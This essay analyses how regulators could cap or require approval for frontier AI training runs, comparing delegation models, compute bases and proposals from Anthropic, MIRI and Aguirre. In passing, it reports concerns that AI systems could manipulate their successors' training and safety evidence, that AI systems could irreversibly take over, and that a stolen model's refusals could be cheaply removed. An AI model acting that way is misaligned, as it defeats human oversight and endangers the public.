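Solving for c gives (1+k)/(1+2k). With k = 0.5, the best flat cap is 0.75.

This cap binds on every project with s above 0.5. Projects below 0.5 contribute 0.0104 to the expected loss because the developer still overshoots, and projects above 0.5 contribute another 0.0104. The total is 0.021, a quarter of the loss with no cap.

The remaining errors go in both directions. A project with a right scale of 0.4 gets 0.6, while one with a right scale of 1 gets 0.75. Harris and Raviv (1996), in *The Capital Budgeting Process*, found the same pattern in a model of how companies allocate capital. In the model, a division's manager knows how productive an investment would be and likes running a bigger division, while headquarters knows less. The company then invests too little when capital is highly productive and too much when it is not. A regulator can't remove both errors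 by moving a flat cap, because raising it worsens the overinvestment and lowering it worsens the underinvestment.

### Adding an approval step

The regulator can do better if it can find out what the developer knows. *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) adds this possibility to the delegation problem. As before, the agent is better informed and prefers higher actions, but the principal can now pay to verify the agent's information. If verification costs little enough, the best possible rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may choose freely below the threshold, and if the threshold constrains it severely enough, it can request verification and receive the efficient amount. This is very close to a commitment limit, with the threshold as the ceiling and verification as the approval step.

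In the illustration, each approval adds f to the loss, so an approval with f = 0.01 adds as much as getting a project's scale wrong by 0.1. The approver learns s exactly and permits exactly s.

If the regulator required approval for everything, every project would have the right scale and the expected loss would be f. With a ceiling c and approval above it, the loss depends on which developers apply. A developer that stops at the ceiling falls short of what it wants by (1+k)s − c. One that applies receives s, which falls short by ks. It prefers to apply only when s is greater than c. There are then three groups:

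- If s is below c/(1+k), the developer takes what it wants and overshoots by ks.
- If s is between c/(1+k) and c, the developer would like more than the ceiling but stops there, because the approver would give it less.
- If s is above c, the developer applies and the regulator pays f.

To find the best ceiling, suppose the regulator raises it by a tiny amount, d. A share d of developers no longer apply, which saves f × d. The developers that stop at the ceiling now overshoot by d more. When an error grows by d, its square grows by about 2d times the error. The errors in this group range from zero to the group's width, w, so they average w/2, and the average squared error grows by about w × d. The group makes up a share w of developers, so its total loss grows by about w² × d.

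Raising the ceiling is worthwhile until the extra loss equals the saving, at w² = f. The width is c − c/(1+k), which equals kc/(1+k). Setting this equal to √f gives the best ceiling:

c = (1+k)√f/k

With k = 0.5 and f = 0.01, the ceiling is 0.3. The projects where the developer chooses freely add 0.0007 to the expected loss, those that stop at the ceiling add 0.0003, and the 70 percent that go to the approver add 0.007, for a total of 0.008.

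| Rule (k = 0.5) | Expected loss, f = 0.01 | Expected loss, f = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Flat cap at 0.75 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Approval of everything | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Freedom up to the best ceiling, approval above it | 0.008 (ceiling 0.3) | 0.024 (ceiling 0.6) |

When the burden of approval is small, most of the benefit comes from having an approver at all. Letting the developer choose freely up to 0.3 reduces the loss only from 0.010 to 0.008. When the burden is four times as large, a ceiling with an approval step is much better than requiring approval for everything but slightly worse than a flat cap.

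A ceiling that sends 70 percent of projects to the approver can therefore be right, because every approval in the illustration corrects a real error. The British housing ministry's low limit was a problem because officials found no such benefit from it.

### How the cost of approval changes the ceiling

The best ceiling rises with the square root of the approval cost, so quadrupling the cost from 0.01 to 0.04 doubles the ceiling from 0.3 to 0.6. Harris and Raviv (1998), in *Capital Budgeting and Delegation*, reached a similar conclusion about companies, where senior managers delegate more when investigating proposals costs more. Delegation works in their model because the lower-level manager's preferences are similar but not identical to those of senior managers.

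For a regulator of AI developers, f would include the salaries of people able to assess a training run and the value lost while the developer waits. A regulator with few technical staff should therefore set a higher ceiling than a well-staffed one. A low ceiling would leave it with a queue of applications it couldn't assess properly, even though it has more reason to worry about what it is missing.

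With k = 0.5, the flat cap does better than the ceiling with approval once f exceeds about 0.033. This result depends on letting every developer that wants approval apply. Many of these applications are hardly worth reviewing. If the ceiling is 0.6 and the right scale is 0.65, keeping the developer at 0.6 causes a loss of only 0.0025, compared with 0.04 for an approval.

The regulator could approve a scale above 0.6 only if the right scale turned out to be at least 0.8. At 0.8, the loss from staying at the ceiling equals the cost of an approval, f. Developers with a right scale between 0.6 and 0.8 would then gain nothing by applying. Only a fifth of projects would go to the approver, and the expected loss would fall from 0.024 to 0.019, below the flat cap's 0.021. With this restriction, an approval step is worth having as long as f is below 0.0625, the flat cap's loss on the project it constrains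 most.

Halac and Yared's escape clause likewise applies only to an agent that is sufficiently constrained. This is difficult in practice because the regulator has to keep its word. Suppose a developer applies for approval anyway and the review shows that 0.7 is the right scale. The regulator has already paid for the review, so it would now do better to permit 0.7. If developers expect it to give in, they will all apply.

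At higher verification costs, a threshold with an escape clause may no longer be the best rule. Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, an earlier version of the article, explains that the principal may instead require verification only for intermediate actions and leave the agent free to choose low or high ones. This saves the cost of verifying the largest requests, and it can work if the permitted high action is so large that an agent with a middling project would rather be verified than take it. Such a rule would be hard to defend for AI models, because the largest training runs would escape review. Halac and Yared also find that the threshold with an escape clause is always best if the principal cannot commit to inefficient decisions after verification. Regulators often can't, which makes this simpler rule more attractive.

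The developer's bias matters as much as the approval cost. If the developer wants only 10 percent more than the right scale (k = 0.1), the expected loss with no cap is 0.003. Requiring approval for everything at a cost of 0.01 would triple that loss, and a loose flat cap of about 0.92 would be best. If the developer wants twice the right scale (k = 1), the ceiling with approval beats the flat cap even when approval costs 0.04, with an expected loss of 0.029 against 0.037. A regulator that doesn't know how far a developer's interests differ from the public's can't tell which case it faces.

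### Approvers who err and developers who compete

In the illustration, the approver always finds the right answer, which no real approver would. Suppose instead that the approver is sometimes too generous and sometimes too strict, with a typical error of 0.1. The average squared error is then 0.01, which adds to the cost of every approval. If an approval already costs 0.01, the error doubles its effective cost, so the regulator should set a higher ceiling.

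A ceiling with an approval step is worse than no cap if the approver accepts the developer's account without checking it. With a ceiling of 0.3, the 80 percent of developers that want more would apply and get everything they asked for. The expected loss would be 0.091, compared with 0.083 for no cap, because the regulator would have paid for the reviews and changed nothing. An approval step therefore helps only if the approver can obtain evidence that the developer doesn't control. A flat cap takes much less expertise to operate, which is an advantage where an approver would be weak or too close to the industry.

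The model also has only one developer. When several compete, each may want a larger run than it would choose alone because it fears falling behind, which raises k and lowers the best ceiling. But a delay in approval may give an advantage to a rival outside the regulator's reach, which raises f and favors a higher ceiling. The right scale for one developer may depend on what the others are building, so solving the problem for each developer separately could give the wrong answer for all of them.

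### Harm that cannot be undone

Squaring errors gives equal weight to an excess and a shortfall of the same size, which is plainly wrong if an excess might cause irreversible harm. Suppose an excess is nine times as bad for the regulator as a shortfall of the same size. With k = 0.5, the best flat cap falls from 0.75 to 0.5. If each approval adds 0.04 to the loss, the best ceiling with approval falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The ceiling with approval now does much better than the flat cap, with an expected loss of 0.035 compared with 0.083. The flat cap has to be low enough to prevent dangerous excesses, so it holds back many projects that an approver could have let through.

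This still assumes that the developer knows the right scale in advance, which it often doesn't at the start of a training run. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a developer that learns whether a technology is beneficial or harmful as it develops it. Development is irreversible, and at any given level of confidence the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator would. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case outcome.

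Under the paper's rule, the developer pays a fixed fee to take part, pays no additional tax on further development, and faces a hard quota. Below the quota, the developer responds fully to bad news. If it becomes pessimistic enough to stop, the more cautious regulator would also want it to stop. The quota protects against "weak optimism", in which the developer is confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same evidence, would not be.

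Weak optimism is especially dangerous when harms are rare and extreme. Each month without a disaster makes the technology look a little safer, so a developer may keep going until one happens. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a tax that rises steadily with development can perform arbitrarily badly in such cases, because the developer keeps finding it worthwhile to pay.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's hard quota is a flat cap for a regulator that cannot verify the developer's private information. Halac and Yared's regulator can pay to verify it, so the quota result need not count against approval. Koh and Sanguanmoo also find that if the regulator learns from its own sources, the quota should change only when the regulator's own beliefs change, so a developer's assurance that its model is safe would not be enough to raise it.

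*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds a second way to learn about a technology. Besides scaling it up, people can wait, since some side effects appear only with time. Scaling up risks an irreversible mistake, while waiting delays the benefits. The rule with the best worst-case outcome limits how far the developer can scale up in each period, and the regulator adjusts that limit as it learns. This resembles OpenAI's 2023 suggestion of limiting how fast compute grows.

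Koh and Sanguanmoo set each period's cap at the level the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator and may go slower. That also benefits the regulator, because the developer is holding back in case bad news arrives, and the regulator has at least as much reason to want that caution.

They also show that, when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this is the only rule among those with the best worst-case guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. A regulator that promised lower taxes later in return for restraint now might prefer to break the promise once the developer had held back, but a speed limit doesn't depend on such a promise. The result still holds if waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer, provided harms are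 no easier to fix at larger scales.

These are theoretical results about worst cases, and a rule chosen for the worst case may be too strict in ordinary ones. Setting the cap is also demanding, because the regulator needs its own view of the likely benefits and harms. If the regulator learned nothing from one period to the next, and waiting did not make the technology safer, it would have no reason to raise the cap, and the speed limit would become a flat cap.

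## What the ceiling should be a share of when the asset is a model

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit restricts how far a developer can scale up in each period, so the regulator must decide what to measure the increase from. Public investment rules, such as India's joint-venture limits, mostly cap an investment at a share of the investor's own money. A rule for AI could likewise limit a developer to a share of what it owns, but a cap based on net worth protects an investor under conditions that mostly fail for AI models. The regulator could instead base the limit on the developer's last approved model, its total compute, the damage it could pay for, or the risk that outside experts think it poses.

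### Why a percentage protects an investor

An Indian state company with a net worth of Rs 20,000 crore could put 15 percent of it, or Rs 3,000 crore, into a joint venture. If the venture fails completely, the company loses that investment but owes nothing towards the venture's debts, because a shareholder in a limited company risks only the price of the shares. The cap on what the company invests therefore also limits what it can lose.

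The cap also depends on an accurate base. If the company's true net worth were Rs 10,000 crore, the same investment would put 30 percent of it at risk. Outside auditors check the figure every year, using standards that would lead another accountant to much the same result.

The company's other holdings must not fail at the same time, either. Suppose it owns stakes in six ventures, each with a one in ten chance of total failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all six fail is one in a million. If all six depend on the same oil price, that chance could be as high as one in ten.

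These conditions sometimes fail in finance too, as Orange County's losses on borrowed money showed, but they hold often enough to make a percentage of net worth useful.

### Where the conditions fail for a model

A developer can lose everything it spends on training a model, but the harm to other people isn't limited to that amount. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) defined catastrophic risk in terms of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion spends $1 billion, or 5 percent of its net worth, on a model that causes $200 billion of damage. Even if the courts took everything the developer owned, other people would bear at least $180 billion of the loss. If the developer grew to be worth $200 billion, a limit of 5 percent of net worth would let it spend $10 billion on one model, although the public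 would be no better able to absorb the damage.

Training cost is also a poor guide to harm because misusing a stolen model may take only a small fraction of it. Under the 2023 policy, a model counted as dangerous if spending less than 1 percent of its training cost on further work could bring out a dangerous ability. Anthropic thought a thief could almost certainly remove a model's trained refusals within the same budget, which is less than $10 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train.

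An auditor would also struggle to measure a model's capabilities. Nobody can measure them before training, and testing the finished model only partly solves this. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that nobody could "truly upper-bound the capabilities" of such models. The problem remained in February 2026, when Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

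Compute is easier to count, though developers usually keep the figures secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. Anthropic has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and METR will publish its risk assessments. An auditor with that access could probably confirm that a training run stayed below a ceiling without revealing the figures.

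Net worth would be the easiest base to audit. Anthropic has filed an S-1, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. American companies submit this document before selling shares to the public, and it includes audited accounts. But those accounts are of little use for predicting how much harm a model could do.

Copying undermines the protection that an investor gets from diversification, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model and they all share the same flaws. A rule that limits a training run to 5 percent of a year's compute leaves the other 95 percent available for running copies. Successive models are not independent bets either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considers the possibility that AI systems used inside AI companies could manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence about whether those systems are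 safe.

An investor wants many independent stakes because gains on some make up for losses on others. Building a variety of unrelated models wouldn't give a developer the same protection against an irreversible failure. Nothing makes up for such a failure, and each extra project adds to the danger. Six independent projects that each have a 1 percent chance of an irreversible failure have a 5.9 percent chance of at least one.

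### The last approved model

Using the last approved model as the base assumes that a modest step up from an examined model is unlikely to bring severe unexpected risks. The best-known step rule, Anthropic's, triggered testing by the company itself but did not require outside approval.

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to test a model for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even mid-training. It also had to test every three months, to catch improvements from later refinement and better tools. Effective compute is roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in training techniques. If a new technique halves the compute needed for a given result, a run of 10^27 FLOP counts as 2 × 10^27. Anthropic estimated effective compute from measured performance, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

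The size of the step depended on a safety buffer. Anthropic aimed to design its tests to give a warning when a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the level it considered dangerous. Suppose a developer's last approved model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the developer has 10^28 FLOP of compute available in a year. Assume for now that its techniques have not improved. If the last model only just avoided triggering a warning, the dangerous level is about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A fourfold step would put the next test at 2 × 10^27, before the model reached that level, while an eightfold step would put it at 4 × 10^27, after the model had passed it.

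As a commitment limit, the fourfold step would let this developer train with up to 2 × 10^27 FLOP before it needed approval. The base would have to stay fixed until the approver had reviewed a new model. If it changed with every model trained, the developer could go from 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 and then to 8 × 10^27, sixteen times its starting point, without approval. With the base fixed between reviews, it would need them at 2 × 10^27 and 8 × 10^27 before it could put its whole year's compute into one run. A twofold step, which Anthropic suggested might suit more dangerous models, would require four reviews.

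If the step is measured in effective compute, a developer needs approval more often when progress speeds up. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic illustrates a year's progress with a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, which together make a ninefold increase in effective compute. A developer improving at that rate would use up a fourfold step in seven to eight months. If two years' worth of progress happened in one, the step would last less than four months.

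Developers estimate effective compute by testing a model, but an approval rule requires the figure before training starts. The developer would have to forecast it, and would have a reason to forecast low. One possible compromise is to count physical operations and multiply them by an efficiency factor that the regulator updates every year. If techniques had become twice as efficient since the hypothetical developer's last approved model, its ceiling would be 10^27 physical FLOP rather than 2 × 10^27.

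In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer from the rule because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It extended the three-month interval to six months after finding that frequent deadlines had led teams to run more tests instead of better ones.

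The fourfold step remained after these changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) measured it by performance in risky domains, starting from the last model that had gone through a comprehensive assessment, so a series of small steps could not add up to a large unexamined one. The policy counted the six-month interval in calendar time because Anthropic had no good way to measure the effect of refinements made after training.

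The current version, in force since July 2026, has no numerical step. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

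Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. None of these decisions requires permission from outside the company. Anthropic still compares new models with ones it has already examined, but it now decides for itself what counts as a significant difference.

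Anthropic used a fourfold step for more than two years, so a rule of this kind is workable. But it could not show that the step was small enough, so a regulator that chose the same number today would be making a reasonable guess.

### The company's total compute

With a ceiling of 5 percent of yearly compute, the hypothetical developer could use 5 × 10^26 FLOP for one run. Its last approved model was the same size, so it would need approval for anything larger. If its total compute then tripled every year, the ceiling would rise to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP after one year and 4.5 × 10^27 after two. The developer would have raised its own ceiling by buying chips, without any approver examining a model in that time.

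If the ceiling is a share of each company's own compute, a company with a tenth of a rival's compute has a tenth of the rival's ceiling, so it would need approval for a model that the rival could train freely. That makes sense if the aim is to stop a company from ruining itself with one failed project, but little sense if the aim is to protect everyone else, who face the same danger whichever company trains the model.

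Total compute has practical advantages as a base because a developer can state it before a run begins and an auditor can check it against chips and cloud contracts. The rule would have to specify whether rented chips count, and whether a run that lasts 14 months counts against one year's compute or two. It would also need a limit on all training combined, because a developer could otherwise use its entire year's compute in twenty runs of 5 percent each.

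A constant share also does not tighten control as models become more dangerous. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, criticizes rules that hold AI research to a constant percentage of compute because most of the delay comes while capabilities are still relatively low, and slowing down is more valuable later. The criticism applies to the group's own proposed minimums of 70 percent of compute for customer inference and 25 percent for safety research. These minimums divide compute by purpose and do not cap the size of a run.

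### The harm a developer could pay for

American law on commercial rocket launches bases its financial requirement on the damage a launch could cause. A company needs a government licence to launch, and the U.S. Code's *Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* section (51 USC 50914) requires the licensee to buy insurance for the "maximum probable loss" or show that it could pay that amount another way. The requirement covers claims by outsiders for death, injury and property damage, and claims by the government for damage to its own property. The Secretary of Transportation sets the amounts after consulting NASA, the Air Force and other agencies.

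The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, defined the maximum probable loss in its 2010 rules as the greatest dollar loss from injury or property damage that can reasonably be expected (FAA 2010). For one class of losses, which includes harm to people working at neighbouring operations, the current regulations in the eCFR count a loss as reasonably expected only if its probability is at least 1 in 100,000. Launch participants, including customers, crew and contractors as well as the licensee, must also waive claims against one another (FAA, *Financial Responsibility*).

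For AI, the ceiling would be the amount the developer could pay in damages from its own funds and insurance. A developer that could pay $20 billion could train a model with a maximum probable loss of $15 billion without external approval, but not one with a maximum probable loss of $60 billion. This addresses the problem that harm can exceed the stake, because the developer may risk only as much damage as it can pay for. A richer company would get a higher ceiling, but with better justification than under a cap based on compute, since it could compensate more people. An insurer would also have a reason to examine the developer's safeguards, because its own money would be at stake.

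The loss is hard to estimate. Engineers know how much fuel a rocket carries, where it will fly and roughly how many people live below. They have no comparable information about a model that does not exist yet and that strangers will use in ways its developer has not thought of.

The probability cut-off causes problems for risks both below and above it. With a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, a developer would not have to cover a $300 billion disaster that has a 1 in 200,000 chance of happening. A 1 percent chance of human extinction is a thousand times the cut-off, but no developer could pay for that loss, and nobody would survive to be compensated. The rule would therefore work best for large but limited harms, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a city's hospitals. For existential risks above the cut-off, every run would exceed the ceiling, and the approver would need some other way to decide.

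### Assessed risk

Risk is the most direct base for the ceiling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability and compute thresholds. According to the paper, AI companies had defined what was too dangerous to release by what a model could do, and had apparently not set limits on the risk itself. Other industries do set such limits.

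Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung describe direct and indirect uses of a risk threshold. In direct use, a decision-maker estimates a project's risk and compares it with the threshold. In indirect use, the threshold informs some other part of the decision. For instance, a regulator might start from the highest acceptable chance of a biological attack and work out which capabilities a developer could safely release with given safeguards. The developer would then have to measure only capabilities, though that is also difficult.

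The AI Futures Project proposes limiting risk directly, for example by requiring each company to incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month. The government would choose several outside assessors and give them employee-level access to each company. They would estimate the risk over a set future period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. The rule would be a flat cap unless companies could ask for permission to exceed it. But in practice it would resemble an approval requirement if a company could not start a run until the assessors had finished.

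One percent a month sounds low, but it compounds. Three companies that each run a 1 percent risk for 17 months accumulate 51 company-months of risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through all of them without a catastrophe is

0.99^51 ≈ 0.60

so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40 percent.

The AI Futures Project chose the monthly figure to fit that total. In its example, the assessors expect a dangerous transition lasting a year and a half, with a 75 percent chance that AI systems irreversibly take over if companies proceed at full speed. They think regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies and a year and a half, 40 percent comes to roughly 1 percent per company per month. The figures are illustrative, and the group says it is highly uncertain about them. They are based on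 how much risk might be avoidable in a race, and the risk that remains may be far more than anyone would call acceptable.

With six companies at the same ceiling, the combined chance of a catastrophe within 17 months rises to 64 percent. A limit per company would therefore need a limit for the whole industry alongside it, much as India caps the total of a state company's joint ventures. Keeping the combined chance for three companies to about 5 percent would require a monthly ceiling of 0.1 percent. These figures assume that the companies' risks are independent. If the three companies' models would all fail in the same months for the same reasons, the combined chance at a 1 percent ceiling would be only 16 percent.

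The AI Futures Project compares its threshold of 1 percent a month with the aviation standard, under which the FAA allows at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. Spread over the roughly 730 hours in a month, a 1 percent risk is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, or roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit. The harm would also be far worse than a plane crash. The group accepts that its threshold is "enormously high" by this comparison, but thinks even 1 percent might be extremely difficult to achieve while AI systems are changing so quickly.

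The aviation figure also rests on much better evidence. Aircraft makers can test parts thousands of times and learn from a long record of flights. Assessors of existential risk would have no past cases to count, and their estimates could differ widely. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.8 and 3 percent. The equally weighted average is 1.3 percent, and the company is over the limit. If the government had not appointed the third assessor, the average would be 0.5 percent and the company could go ahead.

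Existing assessments are not precise enough for such a rule. The METR report that the AI Futures Project cites as a precedent contains no quantitative estimates. METR has also questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report while affirming that the risk is low, as thezvi notes. That conclusion is useful, but it would not settle whether a company's risk was 0.8 or 1.3 percent. The assessors would also have to agree on what they were estimating. A takeover might count as having happened when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's data centre, or only when a billion people are dead, by which time a government might have no power left to intervene.

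The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and that a hostile government could punish a company it disliked through a biased assessment, which would be harder to prove than a false compute count. The group still considers a well-run risk ceiling the best of its proposals, because it rewards whatever makes AI safer. A company could stay under the ceiling by choosing a less efficient but safer design, or by withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving, while a cap on compute would give it no credit for either.

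### One developer under each base

The table applies each base to the developer whose last approved model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and whose yearly compute is 10^28 FLOP. It leaves out a fixed cap in FLOP because such a cap would need no base.

| Base | Example of a ceiling | Largest run without approval | How the ceiling rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last approved model | Four times its compute | 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or less if techniques have improved | The approver reviews a larger model |
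| Total compute | 5 percent of a year's compute | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | The developer buys or rents more chips |
| Harm it could pay for | $20 billion | No FLOP figure until someone estimates the maximum probable loss | The developer gets richer or buys more insurance |
| Assessed risk | 1 percent existential risk per month | No FLOP figure until someone assesses the run | The government changes the limit |

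A developer should be able to use a ceiling to determine when it needs approval. The two bases that follow harm most closely would require assessing every run, even small ones, and that assessment is most of what an approver would do. The last approved model seems the best base for the ceiling itself. The developer can calculate that ceiling in advance, at least in physical operations, and cannot raise it by spending more.

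Assessed risk could then guide the approver's decision on anything larger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Amodei takes a similarly mixed approach to legislation, listing risk assessment requirements and limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves as separate principles.

If the hypothetical developer wanted to train a model with 4 × 10^27 FLOP, it would have to apply for approval, and assessors would estimate the risk before training started. They might approve the run on condition that the developer stopped to test the model at 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A run of 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP would need no approval. If that run produced an unexpectedly dangerous model, the commitment limit would not have prevented it, so the rules would still need to require the developer to test models below the ceiling.

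## Approval tiers and caps for training runs

A ceiling based on the last approved model rises each time a larger one is approved. Most published plans for restricting training instead set fixed limits on the number of operations, often requiring approval above one limit and banning training runs above a higher one. None of these plans is law. Two of the most detailed set the ban at 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

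### A halt led by the United States and China

The stricter limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades. Anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need the coalition's approval and have to accept monitoring. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

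An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and other states with influence over AI development could join later. The coalition could change the thresholds after the agreement took effect. Approval would depend on a run's method as well as its size. Inspectors would check that developers used only approved techniques, perhaps from a list, because a new algorithm could make a small run much more powerful.

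The ban's threshold is very low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, two openly available models from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could still use such models under the ban, but nobody could train new ones with that much compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also want to stop before a dangerous model exists. Once one does, governments would have to control every computer able to run it, which is much harder than controlling the ones able to train it.

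The plan would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips), or their equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days but take almost five years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small, unmonitored cluster could therefore fairly easily evade the approval requirement at 10^22 FLOP, but would struggle to break the ban at 10^24.

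The plan has large drawbacks, which Scher and colleagues accept. The world would forgo useful AI systems, the United States would give up its technological lead, and some of the monitoring powers could help authoritarian governments. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages. Earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a similar draft moratorium that borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

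### Aguirre's caps and safety tiers

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes the higher cap in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. The cap would start at 10^27 FLOP, more than any developer had used for a model when he wrote the chapter in 2025. Developers have kept scaling up since then and rarely publish their figures, so some may have passed that level.

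A separate cap would limit running AI systems to 10^20 operations a second. With a cap on training alone, a company could still connect many copies of a permitted model and run them at very high speed. Aguirre roughly estimates that 10^18 operations a second takes about 1,000 H100 chips, so the cap corresponds to about 100,000 chips.

He concedes that unless the cap were quite low, developers could still build systems that cause serious harm. Below the cap, he would therefore regulate systems according to three properties:

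- Autonomy is the ability to carry out tasks with many steps without much human oversight. A self-driving car has it.
- Generality is the ability to do many kinds of task, including ones the developer did not train for. GPT-4 has it.
- Intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has it.

Under the proposal in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a developer could train a system with one of these properties without telling anyone, but would have to register a system with two. For a system with all three, a national authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training started.

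The best AI agents of 2026 can carry out long tasks on their own and match experts in some fields, so a regulator could reasonably put them in the approval tier even if they were trained with far less than 10^27 FLOP. But the developer would have to forecast the three properties before training, and would have an incentive to predict that the model would fall just short on one of them.

Aguirre also gives an example of how governments could introduce the system. The US government would first ask companies to stop any run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP and open talks with other countries. Within about a year, it would require developers to give notice of runs above 10^25 FLOP by registering them. An international agency would later set the caps in discussions with its member countries. It could lower them as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could offer something close to a proof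 of safety.

### Centralised development and national permits

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would centralise development further. Aguirre describes it as sending all frontier development through a single international body and using outright prohibitions rather than graduated restrictions. He supports it but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan. Private companies would no longer develop frontier models independently, so the question of how much a company may commit would largely disappear.

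The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published model legislation in 2024 that would sort AI systems into tiers of concern and create a federal agency to issue permits for the more worrying ones. Congress could enact such a law without an international agreement, but the law would not bind developers working entirely abroad.

| Plan | What the tier covers | Rule for training | Who decides |
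|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Developer |
| MIRI | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Coalition authorities |
| MIRI | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Executive Council governs the agreement |
| Aguirre | At most one of the three properties | Free | Developer |
| Aguirre | Two properties | Registration (notice) | Developer |
| Aguirre | All three properties | Approval of a safety and security plan | National authority |
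| Aguirre | Above 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 operations a second | Banned | Countries, by international agreement |
| *A Narrow Path* | All frontier development | Only through one international body | International institutions |
| Center for AI Policy | Systems of greater concern | Permit | New federal agency |

### What counts towards the total

As with the UK Treasury's spending limits, a developer could evade any of these numbers if it chose what to count. Aguirre's appendix describes an unusually strict counting method, which starts from a model's output and works back through every computation that could have changed it, including running the model, training it and preparing its data. If another AI system wrote some of the data, that system's training counts as well. The count stops only where a person has significantly changed the material.

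Suppose a developer uses distillation, in which a large model helps train a small one that is cheaper to run. The large model writes training text for the small one, and the developer then improves the small model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well.

| Step | Compute (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the large model | 6.0 |
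| Writing training text with the large model | 0.2 |
| Pretraining the small model | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on the small model | 2.0 |
| Total | 9.2 |

A developer that counted only pretraining would report 10^26 FLOP for the small model. Including reinforcement learning would raise the figure to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Aguirre's method would put it at 9.2 × 10^26 FLOP, just below his cap.

The appendix's definition of training compute clearly covers reinforcement learning, though the appendix does not name it. The definition includes the compute used to generate the model's attempts at tasks and to score them, and if another model does the scoring, it also includes the compute used to train that model. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model, so an auditor who counted only the compute used to update the model could miss much of the total.

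The MIRI draft deals with later training more simply, by banning any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Without such a rule, a developer could keep improving an existing powerful model.

Because Aguirre's count includes earlier models, it grows with each generation. If the developer in the example used its small model to write the data for a third model, training the third model with a further 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP would bring the total to just over 10^27. The third model would be illegal even though its own training used less than a tenth of the cap. This stops a developer from splitting a large project into a series of small ones to stay under the cap. But it could also eventually make it illegal to train even modest models on AI-written text, which is hard to avoid because there is so much of it on the internet.

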